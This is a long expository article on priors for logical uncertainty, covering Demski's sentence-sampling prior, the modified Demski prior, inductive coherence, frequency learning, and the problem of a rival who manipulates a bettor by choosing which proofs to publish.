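Step 2 is uncomputable because no program can determine in general whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates P(A) by repeated sampling, with a time limit t on the search for contradictions. The counters y and n and the time limit t all start at 1.

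1. Start a new list.
2. Draw a sentence, add it to the list and spend time t looking for a contradiction. If one turns up, remove the sentence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains A or ¬A.
4. Add 1 to y if the list contains A, or to n if it contains ¬A. Raise t by 1 and return to step 1.

The estimate of P(A) is y/(y + n).

In the four-sentence case, suppose it takes 1,000 units of time to find the contradiction between p, "p implies q" and ¬q. In the first 1,000 samples the process can keep all three, so whether it includes p depends only on whether p or ¬p comes up first, and p comes up first with probability 2/3. Later samples include p with the correct probability of 9/14, or about 0.6429. The estimate counts all the samples, so the effect of the early errors shrinks as more are drawn. Its expected value is 0.6452 after 10,000 samples and 0.6429 after a million.

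This happens in general because every contradiction takes a finite time to find. As t rises, the chance that a sample contains an undetected contradiction falls toward 0, but the chance of drawing a consistent sample does not.

Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, had given a similar argument for an earlier version of the idea, which weights whole theories by their simplicity. He compares a theory to a program that can never halt but can self-destruct, withdrawing everything it has printed. A theory's weight is added to a prediction when the theory proves it, and removed if the theory turns out to be contradictory. Each change happens at most once, so for any N, the N shortest theories all eventually reach their final state. The only remaining error comes from longer theories, whose total weight shrinks as N grows.

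The argument gives no error bound because no program can determine when that time has come. To do so, it would have to rule out finding a contradiction in any of the N theories through further search. The ordinary sampling error is easy to estimate, at about half a percentage point for 10,000 samples, but it covers only random variation between samples. Suppose the refutation of φ takes 10^50 steps to find, and φ is included in half of the samples until then. The estimate is 0.5 for the first 10^50 samples, the same as for an undecidable sentence with a true probability of 0.5. It is still 0.25 after 2 × 10^50 samples, and it reaches 0.01 only after 5 × 10^51.

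Demski sees some merit in this. If a proof is too long to find in the time allowed, the approximation treats the theorem like any undecidable sentence, so its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. Someone betting on the 10^100th digit of π needs roughly this. The exact prior assigns probability 1 to the correct value. A time-limited search cannot find the digit, but it can quickly prove that exactly one of the ten values is correct. If the ten statements "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" are equally likely to be drawn, and no other sentence bears on the digit, each gets probability 1/10 by symmetry.

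The ten cents here comes from counting alternatives, so it depends on how the language names them. In PA's notation, 7 is SSSSSSS0, which is much longer than 0. For a base-3 digit, if each S halves the chance that a sentence is drawn, the prices of 0, 1 and 2 are 39, 32 and 29 cents. The method has more trouble with frequencies. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, want a predictor to recognize patterns like "this computation returns an error one time in ten". The only alternatives there are "error" and "no error", so if each is equally likely to be drawn first, the method gives 1/2 instead of 1/10.

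### Taking the sentences in a fixed order

Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a variant that replaces the random draws with a fixed list. Slepnev described it in September 2013 in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. The procedure starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. It skips an axiom if the current theory already proves or refutes it. If the axiom is independent, the procedure tosses a coin to decide whether to add it or its negation. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets a positive probability.

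The probabilities depend heavily on the order of the list. Take C ("PA is consistent") and D ("PA with C as an extra axiom is consistent"), and start from PA. If C comes first, it gets probability 1/2. D is then undecided only if C was added, and is refuted otherwise, so it gets 1/4. If D comes first, it gets 1/2. Adding D makes C provable, while adding ¬D leaves C to be decided by a second coin toss, so C gets 3/4.

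General laws also get a low probability if they come late in the list. Suppose the procedure reaches "for all n, φ(n)" only after tossing fair coins for a thousand of its instances. The law is consistent with the earlier choices only if all thousand tosses came up true, so its probability is below 2^-1000. In Demski's process, the law can be drawn before any of its instances, so its probability is at least its chance of being drawn first.

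At the workshop, Slepnev, Christiano and others tried to extend the variant to theories whose contradictions nobody has found yet. They required only local consistency, meaning that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction. But a locally consistent theory may allow neither an axiom nor its negation, and then the procedure cannot continue. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines, and that adding A gives a contradiction in 60 lines, as does adding ¬A. Joining the two proofs gives a contradiction from the theory alone, but this takes more than 100 lines, so the theory still counts as locally consistent. The group considered adjusting the earlier probabilities afterwards, but *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that the results might then oscillate instead of settling, and the group gave the idea up.

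The sampling program above can also get stuck with a list that rejects both A and ¬A. Letting the time limit also grow within each sample, and starting a new list once the old one turns out to contradict itself, is enough to fix this. Garrabrant and colleagues' version of the prior draws programs instead of sentences, and its consistency test includes a check for such deadlocks.

### Comparison with priors over programs

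A prior over sentences can also predict bits. Demski uses one symbol for the whole sequence, one for "put a 0 in front" and one for "put a 1 in front". The probability of the string 0011 is then the probability of the sentence stating that the sequence begins with 0011.

He compares the result with M′₂, a prior over programs that print bits in any order, which excludes any program that prints conflicting bits. One such program reads random bits as axioms and prints every bit that follows from them, and it is excluded if the axioms are inconsistent. M′₂ can therefore reproduce the logical prior with a fixed overhead in program length.

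In the other direction, a sentence can describe any program, but the description may be several times as long. If it is five times as long, a 100-bit program with weight 2^-100 becomes a sentence with weight 2^-500, and reaching the same conclusion from the logical prior may take five times as much evidence. Demski conjectures, but does not prove, that neither prior needs more than a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs.

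### Statements with short names

Hahn adapts the process to a mathematician with finite memory by drawing only from the finite set of sentences the mathematician has in mind. The process stops when every remaining sentence contradicts the list or follows from it. This version tends to a coherent limit as the set grows, and it respects the floor. A program can compute its probabilities, though probably not quickly, and it is unclear how to update them quickly on a new axiom. Christiano was the first to point out that this version also seems to lack the fourth property on Hahn's list, which concerns statistical statements.

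Let φ be a new symbol about which the axioms say nothing, so that φ(1), φ(2) and so on are unrelated statements. Let X be the sentence "exactly 90% of φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true". Someone who learns only X should price each φ(n) at about 90 cents. The prior prices those with short names at about 50 cents, for the following reasons:

1. φ(n) and ¬φ(n) are equally likely draws, so each φ(n) starts at 1/2.
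2. X could come true by luck, through coin tosses that happen to give 90% true. In those runs each φ(n) would indeed be true with probability 0.9. But the chance of so lopsided a result is about 1 in 10^(1.6 × 10^99). The process can also draw X itself, and if X is 300 bits long the chance of that is at least about 2^-300. Practically every run in which X is true is therefore one that drew X, or a sentence implying it, early on.
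3. With X on the list, the process goes on choosing between φ(n) and ¬φ(n) with equal chances. X rules out neither until 10^99 statements are false or 9 × 10^99 are true.
4. After about 2 × 10^99 statements, half of them are false and the quota of falsehoods is used up. X then forces the remaining 8 × 10^99 to be true.

The overall average is correct, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If the process reached the statements in a uniformly random order, each would get 0.9. But it tends to reach short names first. The table shows the result when the process draws nothing else after X, the numbers appear in decimal notation, and each extra digit makes a draw 11 times less likely.

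| Length of n | Share settled by a coin toss | Probability of φ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 98 digits | nearly all | 0.50 |
| 99 digits | 79% | 0.61 |
| 100 digits | 13% | 0.93 |

A short formula can also define a 100-digit number. Hahn's example is the last 100 digits of the integer part of π times 7^(7^(7^7)). Nothing connects this number to φ, yet the prior gives φ a probability of about 0.5 for it because its definition is short. If the true statements are spread evenly, a bettor who sells tickets at these prices on statements about numbers with short definitions loses an average of 40 cents per ticket.

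General laws weaken this effect slightly. The law "φ(n) is true unless n is a multiple of 10" is consistent with X, while "φ(n) is true only if n is a multiple of 10" contradicts it. Learning X therefore raises the probability of many laws that make most of the statements true. But such a law is much longer than "φ(1)", so φ(1) or its negation is usually drawn first.

An obvious remedy is to draw every sentence in the finite set with equal probability. This removes the bias towards short names, but it also removes any preference for simple hypotheses, and the floor depends on that preference. The workshop considered three other ideas but did not work out any of them in full.

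**Maximum entropy.** Christiano suggested, mainly to make the prior easier to compute, choosing the coherent P that maximizes an entropy-like quantity such as

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where μ(φ) is 2 to the power of minus the length of φ. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is, so this P commits itself no more than coherence requires. By itself the formula keeps the bias. Consider only the statements φ(n) and their negations, and require their average probability to be 0.9. The maximum then gives each φ(n) log-odds inversely proportional to its weight. If a typical statement gets 0.9, one with ten times the weight gets only 0.55.

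**Weighted frequencies.** Hahn found it most promising to condition on a different sentence, "a random φ(n), chosen according to μ, is true with probability 90%". Combined with the entropy formula, this works well in the simple case just described. Every φ(n) gets 0.9, because the weights now appear in both the quantity to be maximized and the constraint, and so cancel. This would not fix Demski's process, which would still toss a fair coin for φ(1) long before the quota of falsehoods ran out. The language also has no symbol for μ, though Hahn thinks one could add symbols for it and extend the definition of coherence to cover them.

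The truth values of a thousand statements, 90% of them true, can be described in about 469 bits, while a thousand fair coin tosses take about 1,000. If the process tossed coins to choose the bits of a compressed description of the whole group, the statements could automatically come out true with the right frequency. Hahn considered this approach less promising.

The difficulty remained after the workshop. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* summarized a year of research in which its researchers could make probabilities follow logical patterns or match observed frequencies, but found it hard to do both at once.

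### Laws that never become certain

The other known fault is that a general law does not approach probability 1 as its instances accumulate. Suppose φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all turn out to be true. The process can also draw a rival to the law "for all n, φ(n)":

"0 belongs to N, the next number after any member of N belongs to N, φ is true of every member of N, and φ is false of something."

Here N is a new symbol that PA's induction axioms do not cover. The rival contradicts the law but implies φ(0), φ(1) and every other instance of it, so no number of instances can refute the rival. If runs that keep the rival are a thousandth as common as runs that keep the law, confidence in the law levels off at about 0.999.

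Demski holds that this behavior fits the semantics of first-order logic, the kind of logic PA uses. First-order axioms cannot state that 0, S0, SS0 and so on are the only objects, so some structures satisfy all of PA's axioms and also contain objects larger than any of these. "For all n, φ(n)" also covers these larger objects. Its truth therefore requires more than the truth of its instances, and a reasoner who has checked only the instances has some reason to remain uncertain. Demski concedes that the behavior seems undesirable in other cases, such as the whole numbers, where every number is 0 or can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps.

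A bettor loses little when the rival is rare. Selling a ticket on a true law for 99.9 cents instead of a dollar is a far smaller error than selling a ticket worth 90 cents for 50.

The exact prior already assigns probability 1 to every true instance of an arithmetical claim such as Gödel's about π, so checking instances can change probabilities only in the approximations, where many instances are still unproved. Demski expects a law's probability in the approximations to tend to rise as its instances turn out true, even if the law has a proof too long to find. He adds that making this precise would take further assumptions about the approximation.

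Imposing the Gaifman condition would remove the fault. But in July 2013 Demski wrote to Marcus Hutter in the mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* that the condition seemed useless for probabilities meant to represent uncertainty about mathematics, because no program could approximate probabilities that satisfy it.

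## Drawing programs that print sentences

Demski's process adds one sentence at a time, so it can never adopt an infinite list of claims in a single step. Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant changed this by drawing programs instead of sentences. The result is known as the modified Demski prior, and Garrabrant and colleagues define it by the following process:

1. Start with a theory, here PA.
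2. Feed random bits to a universal machine and read its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite.
3. If the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, keep all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Return to step 2, and never stop.

P(S) is the probability that the process keeps S at some point. The process discards a program's whole list if it contains a single bad sentence, so a program that prints a thousand theorems and then 0 = S0 contributes nothing. For every sentence, some program prints only that sentence, and the process eventually draws that program, so it eventually settles every sentence. The kept sentences form a complete extension of PA, and the probabilities are coherent.

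Suppose some program of ℓ bits prints only S, and PA does not refute S. The first ℓ random bits spell out this program with probability 2^-ℓ. At that point the process has kept nothing except PA, so it keeps S. Therefore

P(S) ≥ 2^-ℓ.

This floor resembles the one on Hahn's list, but ℓ is now the length of a program that prints the sentence rather than of the sentence itself. For example, PA's notation writes the number 2^20 with 1,048,576 copies of S. If each copy halves the chance of drawing a sentence about that number, Hahn's kind of floor is below 2^-1,000,000. A program can print all the copies with a short loop, so if the program for the whole sentence is 100 bits long, the new floor is 2^-100.

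The same reasoning works for infinite lists. PA's rule of induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language can express. If the process starts with no axioms and a 500-bit program prints the axioms of PA, the process adopts all of them in its first step with probability at least 2^-500. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* presents this as the key advance over drawing sentences.

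### A list of claims and a law about the list

In a slightly richer language, the original prior could try to do the same thing by drawing the sentence "every sentence that program T prints is true", which is only a little longer than a description of T. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains why this is not enough.

Suppose T prints only theorems. The original process might first draw "not every sentence that T prints is true". This sentence is consistent with the axioms, because first-order axioms cannot rule out objects larger than every ordinary number, and T could print a false sentence at a step numbered by one of those objects. Once the process keeps this sentence, it must reject "every sentence that T prints is true" whenever it draws it.

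Under the modified prior, the process can still draw a program that prints "not every sentence that T prints is true". But that sentence does not contradict anything on T's list, so the process keeps the whole list when it later draws T. Only an earlier list that contradicts a particular sentence printed by T could prevent this, and no consistent list contradicts a theorem.

The difference affects the approximations, where most of the proofs are still missing. It does not affect the final probabilities of the sentences on T's list, since every coherent assignment gives theorems probability 1. For example, let the nth statement be "no proof in PA with fewer than 10^n symbols ends in 0 = S0". A short program prints all of these statements, and if PA is consistent, each is a theorem, because PA can verify it by checking finitely many strings. Once n is large, the approximations described below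 give the nth statement a probability near 1 by stage n, long before anyone could check the strings. The probability of "PA is consistent", which implies all of these statements, stays below 1 forever, because the probability of its negation never falls below a fixed positive number.

### The "consistent enough" test

Like the consistency check in the original process, step 3 is uncomputable, so Garrabrant and colleagues approximate the process in stages. At stage n, the procedure starts with the first n axioms of PA and draws 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each. It runs the universal machine on each string for 2^n steps, which produces a finite list of sentences. It then goes through the lists in order and keeps each one that passes a test when combined with everything already kept. The estimate Mₙ(φ) is the probability, over all possible random strings, that the procedure keeps φ.

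The calculation is finite but too large to carry out in practice. Stage 10 uses 1,024 strings of 1,024 bits each, so an exact answer requires going through 2^1,048,576 cases, or about 10^315,653.

The test rejects a set of sentences in either of two situations:

- A proof of length at most 2^n derives a contradiction from the set.
- For some subset of it and some sentence φ of length at most 2^n, the test rejects both the subset with φ added and the subset with ¬φ added.

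The second rule removes the deadlock that caused the 2013 workshop's attempt to use local consistency to fail. A theory that yields one short contradiction with A and another with ¬A can pass the first rule and then block both sentences, but the second rule rejects that theory.

The second rule also has to apply to its own results. Suppose ¬A leads to a short contradiction by itself, while A leads to one only when either B or ¬B is added. The second rule then rejects the theory with A added. Since the first rule rejects the theory with ¬A added, the second rule rejects the original theory too. Garrabrant and colleagues' verbal description mentions only short refutations of both answers, but their pseudocode applies the whole test recursively, and their proof depends on this recursion.

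Neither rule rejects a consistent set. At least one of φ and ¬φ can be added to such a set without making it inconsistent, so the second rule never applies. The test passes some inconsistent sets, but it detects any given contradiction once n is large enough. Mₙ(φ) therefore converges to P(φ).

As with the original prior, there is no bound on the error at a given stage. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* argues that infinite lists make such a bound impossible even without the difficulty of testing consistency. Suppose we draw one program and stop it only when its list contradicts itself by the rules of truth tables, which a machine can check. A program that has printed a million sentences without such a contradiction may print φ next or may never print it, and we cannot fix in advance a time by which we will know which. The post proposes replacing these programs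 with ones that accept or reject each proposed sentence within a known time.

### Inductive coherence

Convergence says nothing about an estimate made before the proof arrives. To constrain these estimates, Garrabrant and colleagues define inductive coherence, which MIRI notes was originally called uniform coherence. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = S0. A method with estimates Mₙ is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

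1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0.
2. If φ₁, φ₂, ... is a quickly computable sequence and PA proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are the nth members of three quickly computable sequences, and PA proves for every n that exactly one of the three is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

The first condition requires only that the probability assigned to contradictions approach zero. The second requires the estimates to converge along any sequence in which each statement implies the next, such as "program f outputs 1 on at least one of its first n inputs" as n grows. Since every sentence implies itself, a sequence that repeats one sentence forever also qualifies, so the estimates for each individual sentence must converge.

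The third condition is the most useful. It compares estimates of the nth statements of three sequences at stage n, even though the proofs relating those statements may not be found until much later. Several results follow from suitable choices of the sequences.

- **Theorems.** If every φₙ is a theorem, exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true. Since Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.
- **Equivalent statements.** If PA proves that φₙ and ψₙ are equivalent, then exactly one of φₙ, ¬φₙ and ⊥ is true, and exactly one of ψₙ, ¬φₙ and ⊥. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ) tends to 0.
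- **More than three alternatives.** Suppose exactly one of A, B, C and D is true. The estimates for A, B and "C or D" add up to nearly 1, and so do those for C, D and "neither C nor D". Adding these sums and subtracting the estimates for "C or D" and "neither C nor D", which also total nearly 1, leaves the estimates for A, B, C and D. Their total is therefore nearly 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- **Endless alternatives.** Let φₙ be "f outputs 1 for the first time on input n". At most one of these statements is true, and Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 0. The reason is that the estimates for "one of the first n statements is true" converge by condition 2, so the nth statement can add less and less.

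Repeating the argument for four alternatives extends it to the ten possible values of the 10^n-th digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limit P is coherent, by applying the conditions to sequences that repeat the same sentences.

Stage n may take exponential time or worse, as the count of cases at stage 10 illustrates, so "by stage n" does not mean "quickly". An August 2015 version of the definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* does not require the sequences to be quickly computable. While a program works on its next sentence, it counts as still presenting its latest one, so the method has more time to recognize patterns that take longer to write down. That version left open whether any method could satisfy the definition, a question the modified Demski prior resolved.

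### Believing theorems before finding their proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the estimates Mₙ are inductively coherent. The central idea is already visible for a quickly computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on:

1. Some program w prints the whole sequence in order. For all large n, it reaches φₙ within the 2^n steps allowed at stage n.
2. The procedure almost certainly draws w. If w has 20 bits, at least one of the 2^20 draws at stage 20 begins with w about 63% of the time. At stage 24 there are 16 times as many draws, and all of them miss w only about once in nine million runs.
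3. The procedure could reject w's list only because of something it kept earlier. But w prints only theorems, so an earlier list that contradicts w's list contradicts PA itself. A finite proof shows this, and from some stage on the test finds the proof and rejects the earlier list.
4. The procedure then keeps everything w prints, including φₙ, even if the shortest proof of φₙ is far longer than 2^n.

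The test searches only for refutations. A list of theorems has none, so it passes at every stage, however long its proofs are.

A false claim with a very long refutation also passes the test for a while, so a program that prints only ¬φₙ can pass if it is drawn before w. This is unlikely when n is large, because the program has to specify n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. If its other instructions take 20 bits, the same as w, its weight is 1/n² of w's weight. At n = 100 it is drawn before w in one run out of 10,001, and this fraction falls as n grows.

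Condition 3 follows from the result for theorems. A program can print the sentence "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for every n. These sentences are all theorems, so at large stages the procedure nearly always keeps the nth one. Programs that print only φₙ, or only ¬φₙ, have a weight of roughly 1/n² times a constant, so with 2^n draws the procedure almost certainly considers both. It cannot keep both, and it must keep one, because the second rule of the test prevents it from accepting a set to which it could add neither. The same is true of ψₙ and χₙ. If it kept none of the three statements, or two of them, there would be a short proof of a contradiction. So nearly every run keeps exactly one, and the three estimates add up to nearly 1.

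The proof of condition 2 sorts the possible extensions of PA by the first n for which φₙ is true, with one more case in which no φₙ is true. The estimates converge in each case, so their weighted average converges too. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives an earlier version of the whole argument and credits it mainly to Fallenstein.

### The digit of π again

Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of the 10^n-th digit of π to add up to nearly 1. Assigning 0.1 to each value meets this requirement, but so does assigning 0.55 to 7 and 0.05 to each of the other nine. Inductive coherence constrains probabilities only through the relations that PA proves within each group of statements, and the claim that remote digits are 7 about a tenth of the time is not such a relation.

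Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of computations that output a 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no polynomial-time algorithm predicts the outputs with a smaller average squared error than always answering 1/10. A good predictor should then answer about 1/10 until it can compute the output, but they see no reason to expect an inductively coherent predictor to do this. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), logical inductors do come to assign about 10% to each possible value of a late digit of π if those digits are hard to predict.

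A method could still learn frequencies even though the definition does not require it, so the modified Demski prior's treatment of them is worth examining separately.

### A coin that lands heads 30% of the time

Demski tried the simplest case, adding to PA's language a new symbol H, where H(n) means "flip n lands heads". PA's axioms don't mention H. The coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a bettor who has seen 100 flips wants to price a bet on heads for the next one.

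Consider a program that makes a claim about every flip, using its random bits to claim heads with probability 0.3. This is the best that such a program can do. The claims match a typical flip at a cost of about 0.88 bits, since

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88.

After N flips, the versions of the program that have always been right have a weight of about 2^(−0.88N), ignoring constants. At N = 100, this is 2^(−88).

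Other programs print nothing about the first 100 flips and start with flip 101, so the known flips cannot contradict them. They only have to specify where to start, which takes about 2 log₂ 101 bits, or 13. Their weight is therefore roughly 2^-13, which is 2^75 times the weight of the programs that predicted every flip. Because these programs don't use the results of the first 100 flips, one that prints H(101) is about as long as one that prints ¬H(101), and the price of heads stays near 50 cents instead of falling to 30. The gap in weight widens with more flips, because 0.88N grows much faster than 2 log₂ N.

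Demski presented this argument as a sketch, and it is one. It compares programs that predict every flip with programs that predict none, but leaves out programs that predict only some. For example, a program that starts at flip 91 needs about 13 bits to specify its starting point and loses about 9 more bits on ten flips, so it has a weight of about 2^-22. That is still much less than 2^-13, but there are very many ways to choose which flips to predict. Demski thought it very unlikely that all these programs together would change the conclusion, but he did not know how to show that they wouldn't.

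The argument has a more serious fault. In *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision*, Demski writes that it "does not work as stated" because it does not account for the difference between two ways of learning the flips. One is to add them to the axioms at the start, in which case the argument still seems to hold. The other is to leave the axioms unchanged and condition the finished prior on the flips, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. The four-sentence example showed the same difference on a small scale.

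Conditioning removes the advantage of silence. If the process first keeps a list that contains only H(101), it still has to settle the first 100 flips with later draws. The run counts only if those draws match what the bettor saw, and this takes at least about 88 bits, just as it does for programs that predict every flip. A run that began with a silent program therefore has a weight of about 2^-13 × 2^-88 = 2^-101, compared with 2^-88 for a run that began with a good predictor. Specifying the starting point now only lowers a run's weight, and the price of heads approaches 30 cents. These conditional probabilities are also approximable, since Mercier and colleagues point out that a ratio of two approximable probabilities is approximable when both are positive.

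Demski gave the positive result a firmer basis in *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*. A program of some fixed length c can pass its remaining random bits to the machine behind the universal prior and turn each output bit into a claim about a flip. PA does not constrain H, so it cannot contradict these claims. The modified prior therefore gives every finite sequence of flips at least 2^-c times the weight that the universal prior gives it. If a program for a 30% coin takes k bits, and c + k is 100, the modified prior's total loss over a million flips is at most 100 bits more than the roughly 881,000 bits lost by a bettor who knows the coin's bias.

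The converse does not hold, so the modified prior allows for more patterns than the universal prior. One program prints the claim "the flip numbered by φ's Gödel number is heads if and only if φ" for every sentence φ of PA. The process keeps this list with a fixed positive probability, and the flips then encode a complete extension of PA. The universal prior's total weight on strings that agree with such an extension falls to 0 as the strings get longer.

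### Silence about mathematical facts

PA already settles what the bettor on π is predicting, whereas coin flips come from outside the theory. Demski's group first ran into the problem while thinking about cases like this. Let f be a program that outputs 1 on 30% of its inputs, with no pattern that a fast program could exploit, and suppose the search has computed its first 100 outputs. The approximation discards programs that print sentences contradicting those outputs and keeps programs that print nothing about them. It does not condition on the proofs, so the comparison between 2^-88 and 2^-13 applies again, and the probability of "f(101) = 1" may stay near 50%.

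In *The Two Update Problem Part 1*, Demski reports that he and Garrabrant found this double standard in every prior of the kind they devised. For a finite set of axioms, one can easily fix the definition by starting from no axioms and defining the prior for a theory as the original prior conditioned on that theory. This changes the definition but not the approximation, which still accounts for new proofs by discarding whatever they contradict.

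*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* turns this into an informal conjecture that natural approximations of the prior fail to learn the frequencies of computable facts, even when there is time to compute every earlier answer before predicting the next one. Because programs can be selective about which sentences they make claims about, these approximations reward them too much for making no claim.

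As Christiano pointed out to Demski, prediction researchers call this setting "sleeping experts", since each expert may skip some questions. Garrabrant's method in *Subsequence Induction Draft* scores each program only on the questions it answers within a time limit. On those questions, the product of the probabilities that the method gives to the correct answers is at least some positive constant times the program's own product. If a program's constant is 2^-20, the method's total loss on those questions exceeds the program's by at most 20 bits. A program that answers "30%" on every input therefore moves the method's predictions toward 30%, and programs that don't answer cannot cancel its influence.

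Demski's second conjecture is that the modified prior could learn the frequencies as well if it started without PA's axioms and conditioned on each statement as PA proves it. A silent program would then lose weight along with the others, as it does with the coin. He has a reason to expect this but has not proved it.

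## Updating on proofs that someone else selects

Demski's second conjecture requires the bettor to condition on each statement as PA proves it, so the bettor's prices depend on which proofs arrive first. Suppose the proofs come from a rival who has a faster computer and also trades tickets with the bettor. The rival publishes only correct proofs but chooses which ones to publish.

Let A be an open statement priced at 50 cents, and let B be another open statement that has probability 1/2 whether or not A is true. The four combinations of A and B each have weight 1/4. If the rival publishes a proof of "A implies B", the bettor must rule out the combination "A and not B". A is true in one of the three that remain, so its probability falls to 1/3.

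The rival can repeat this with any new statement that has probability 1/2 given A and the proofs so far. Each proof removes half of A's remaining weight and none of the weight of "not A". The odds on A go from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and is 1/1025 after ten such proofs.

Proofs of "not A implies B" have the opposite effect. If B has probability 1/2 given "not A", each such proof removes half the weight of "not A", so successive proofs raise P(A) from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Six proofs change the odds on A from 1:8 to 8:1. The rival can therefore buy a ticket on A for 11 cents, publish six proofs and sell it back for 89 cents.

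Everything the rival publishes can be true and have little to do with A. If B is a theorem, then "A implies B" is a theorem too, whatever A is. The rival gains by publishing this weaker statement and withholding the proof of B, because that proof would have led the bettor to rule out both combinations with "not B", leaving A at 1/2.

Lowering the probability of A is sometimes the right response to such a proof. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof from the axiom of choice that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion incredible may reasonably come to doubt the axiom.

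It is less clear how to update on everyday "if" statements. *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* (Günther and Trpin, 2022) discusses Harry, who sees Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. Harry sensibly becomes more confident that she passed. By contrast, a mathematical implication "if A, then B" only rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so conditioning on it can only lower the probability of A or leave it unchanged.

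### Why the rival never runs out of proofs

A bettor might hope that suitable statements B are rare. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that they never run out. The simplest version of the theorem, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the bettor's probabilities:

- A program can compute them.
- They are coherent as far as truth tables go. For example, P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1.
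- No theorem of PA has probability 0.

Then for any sentence A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the rival can choose theorems of PA that push P(A) as close to 0 as the rival likes, or as close to 1. To push it down, the rival does the following:

1. Run a proof search to list the theorems of PA.
2. For each theorem B, compute the bettor's probability of B given A.
3. When this is at most 1/2, publish a proof of "A implies B".
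4. Update a copy of the bettor's probabilities and return to step 1.

The rival always reaches step 3. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities. But no program can separate them, for the same reason that no program computes a coherent assignment over PA. The three assumptions still hold after each update, so the search succeeds again. To raise the probability of A, the rival applies the same steps to "not A".

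The same problem affects statements that can be proved or disproved in PA. A ticket on "the digit is a 7" starts at ten cents, or odds of 1:9. Seven proofs that each at least double the odds raise it to at least 93 cents, and the price stays wrong until someone computes the digit.

Demski had aimed the theorem at his own earlier proposal in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, where the bettor conditions on "PA proves B" instead of on B. He wanted the bettor to respond to proofs by ordinary Bayesian updating, with no separate rule for new theorems. The rival can manipulate this bettor too, though the conditions are slightly different. The rival can push A's probability down if the bettor is unsure whether PA refutes A, and up if the bettor is unsure whether PA proves A. Whatever other proofs arrive, the rival can insert enough theorems between them to make some sentence's probability swing forever,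 coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

### Predicting the rival

The rival does not even need to search for surprising theorems. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski considers a rival that goes through all of PA's theorems B₁, B₂ and so on, and publishes a proof of "A implies Bₙ" for each. Each proof multiplies the odds on A by the probability that the bettor gave Bₙ, assuming A and the earlier proofs. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the odds on A would never fall below 89% of their starting value.

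No computable prior can predict theorems that well. If the product levelled off above zero, then from some stage on, every theorem still to come would already have a probability above 1/2 given A. A program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences. So the product tends to 0 and takes P(A) with it, even if the rival follows a simple routine and the bettor has far more computing power. (A bettor who has already proved Bₙ independently loses nothing when "A implies Bₙ" appears.)

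Demski is mainly worried about the bettor's own proof search. The rival represents a search that happens to find proofs in a misleading order, so a bettor could end up confident of the wrong answer even without a rival.

The natural Bayesian reply is to account for how the evidence was chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer who is selling a box that may contain a diamond, and who must tell the truth but can leave things out. The buyer should consider what the arguer would have mentioned if the box held a diamond and if it didn't. Similarly, a bettor who knew that the rival publishes "A implies B" only when B is a theorem would treat each such proof as a proof of B and leave A at 50 cents. Demski heard a similar suggestion at MIRI, but in 2016 he had no good way to model the rival's choices.

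There is a limit to how well any such model can work. Suppose a computable prior treats every published statement as true and can learn any computable rule for what comes next. Let a proof search publish all the theorems of PA in a fixed order. Once the prior is more than 50% confident that this list will continue, it must already give every theorem on the list a probability above 1/2, including those that the search won't reach for a million years. That is the same impossible separation. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* concludes that a prior must be uncomputable, be incoherent, or fail to become certain of some patterns that do continue.

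### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat accepted the last of these drawbacks and found a prior that Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) and drew as a comic in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). The prior makes two changes to Demski's process of drawing sentences by weight.

The process discards a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the list so far, so it may keep a sentence if showing the contradiction requires a long arithmetical proof. The bettor treats the list as the order in which proofs arrive. When a proof of S arrives at step n, the bettor conditions on "S is the nth sentence on the list", which is more specific than "S is true". P(A) is the chance that A appears anywhere on the list.

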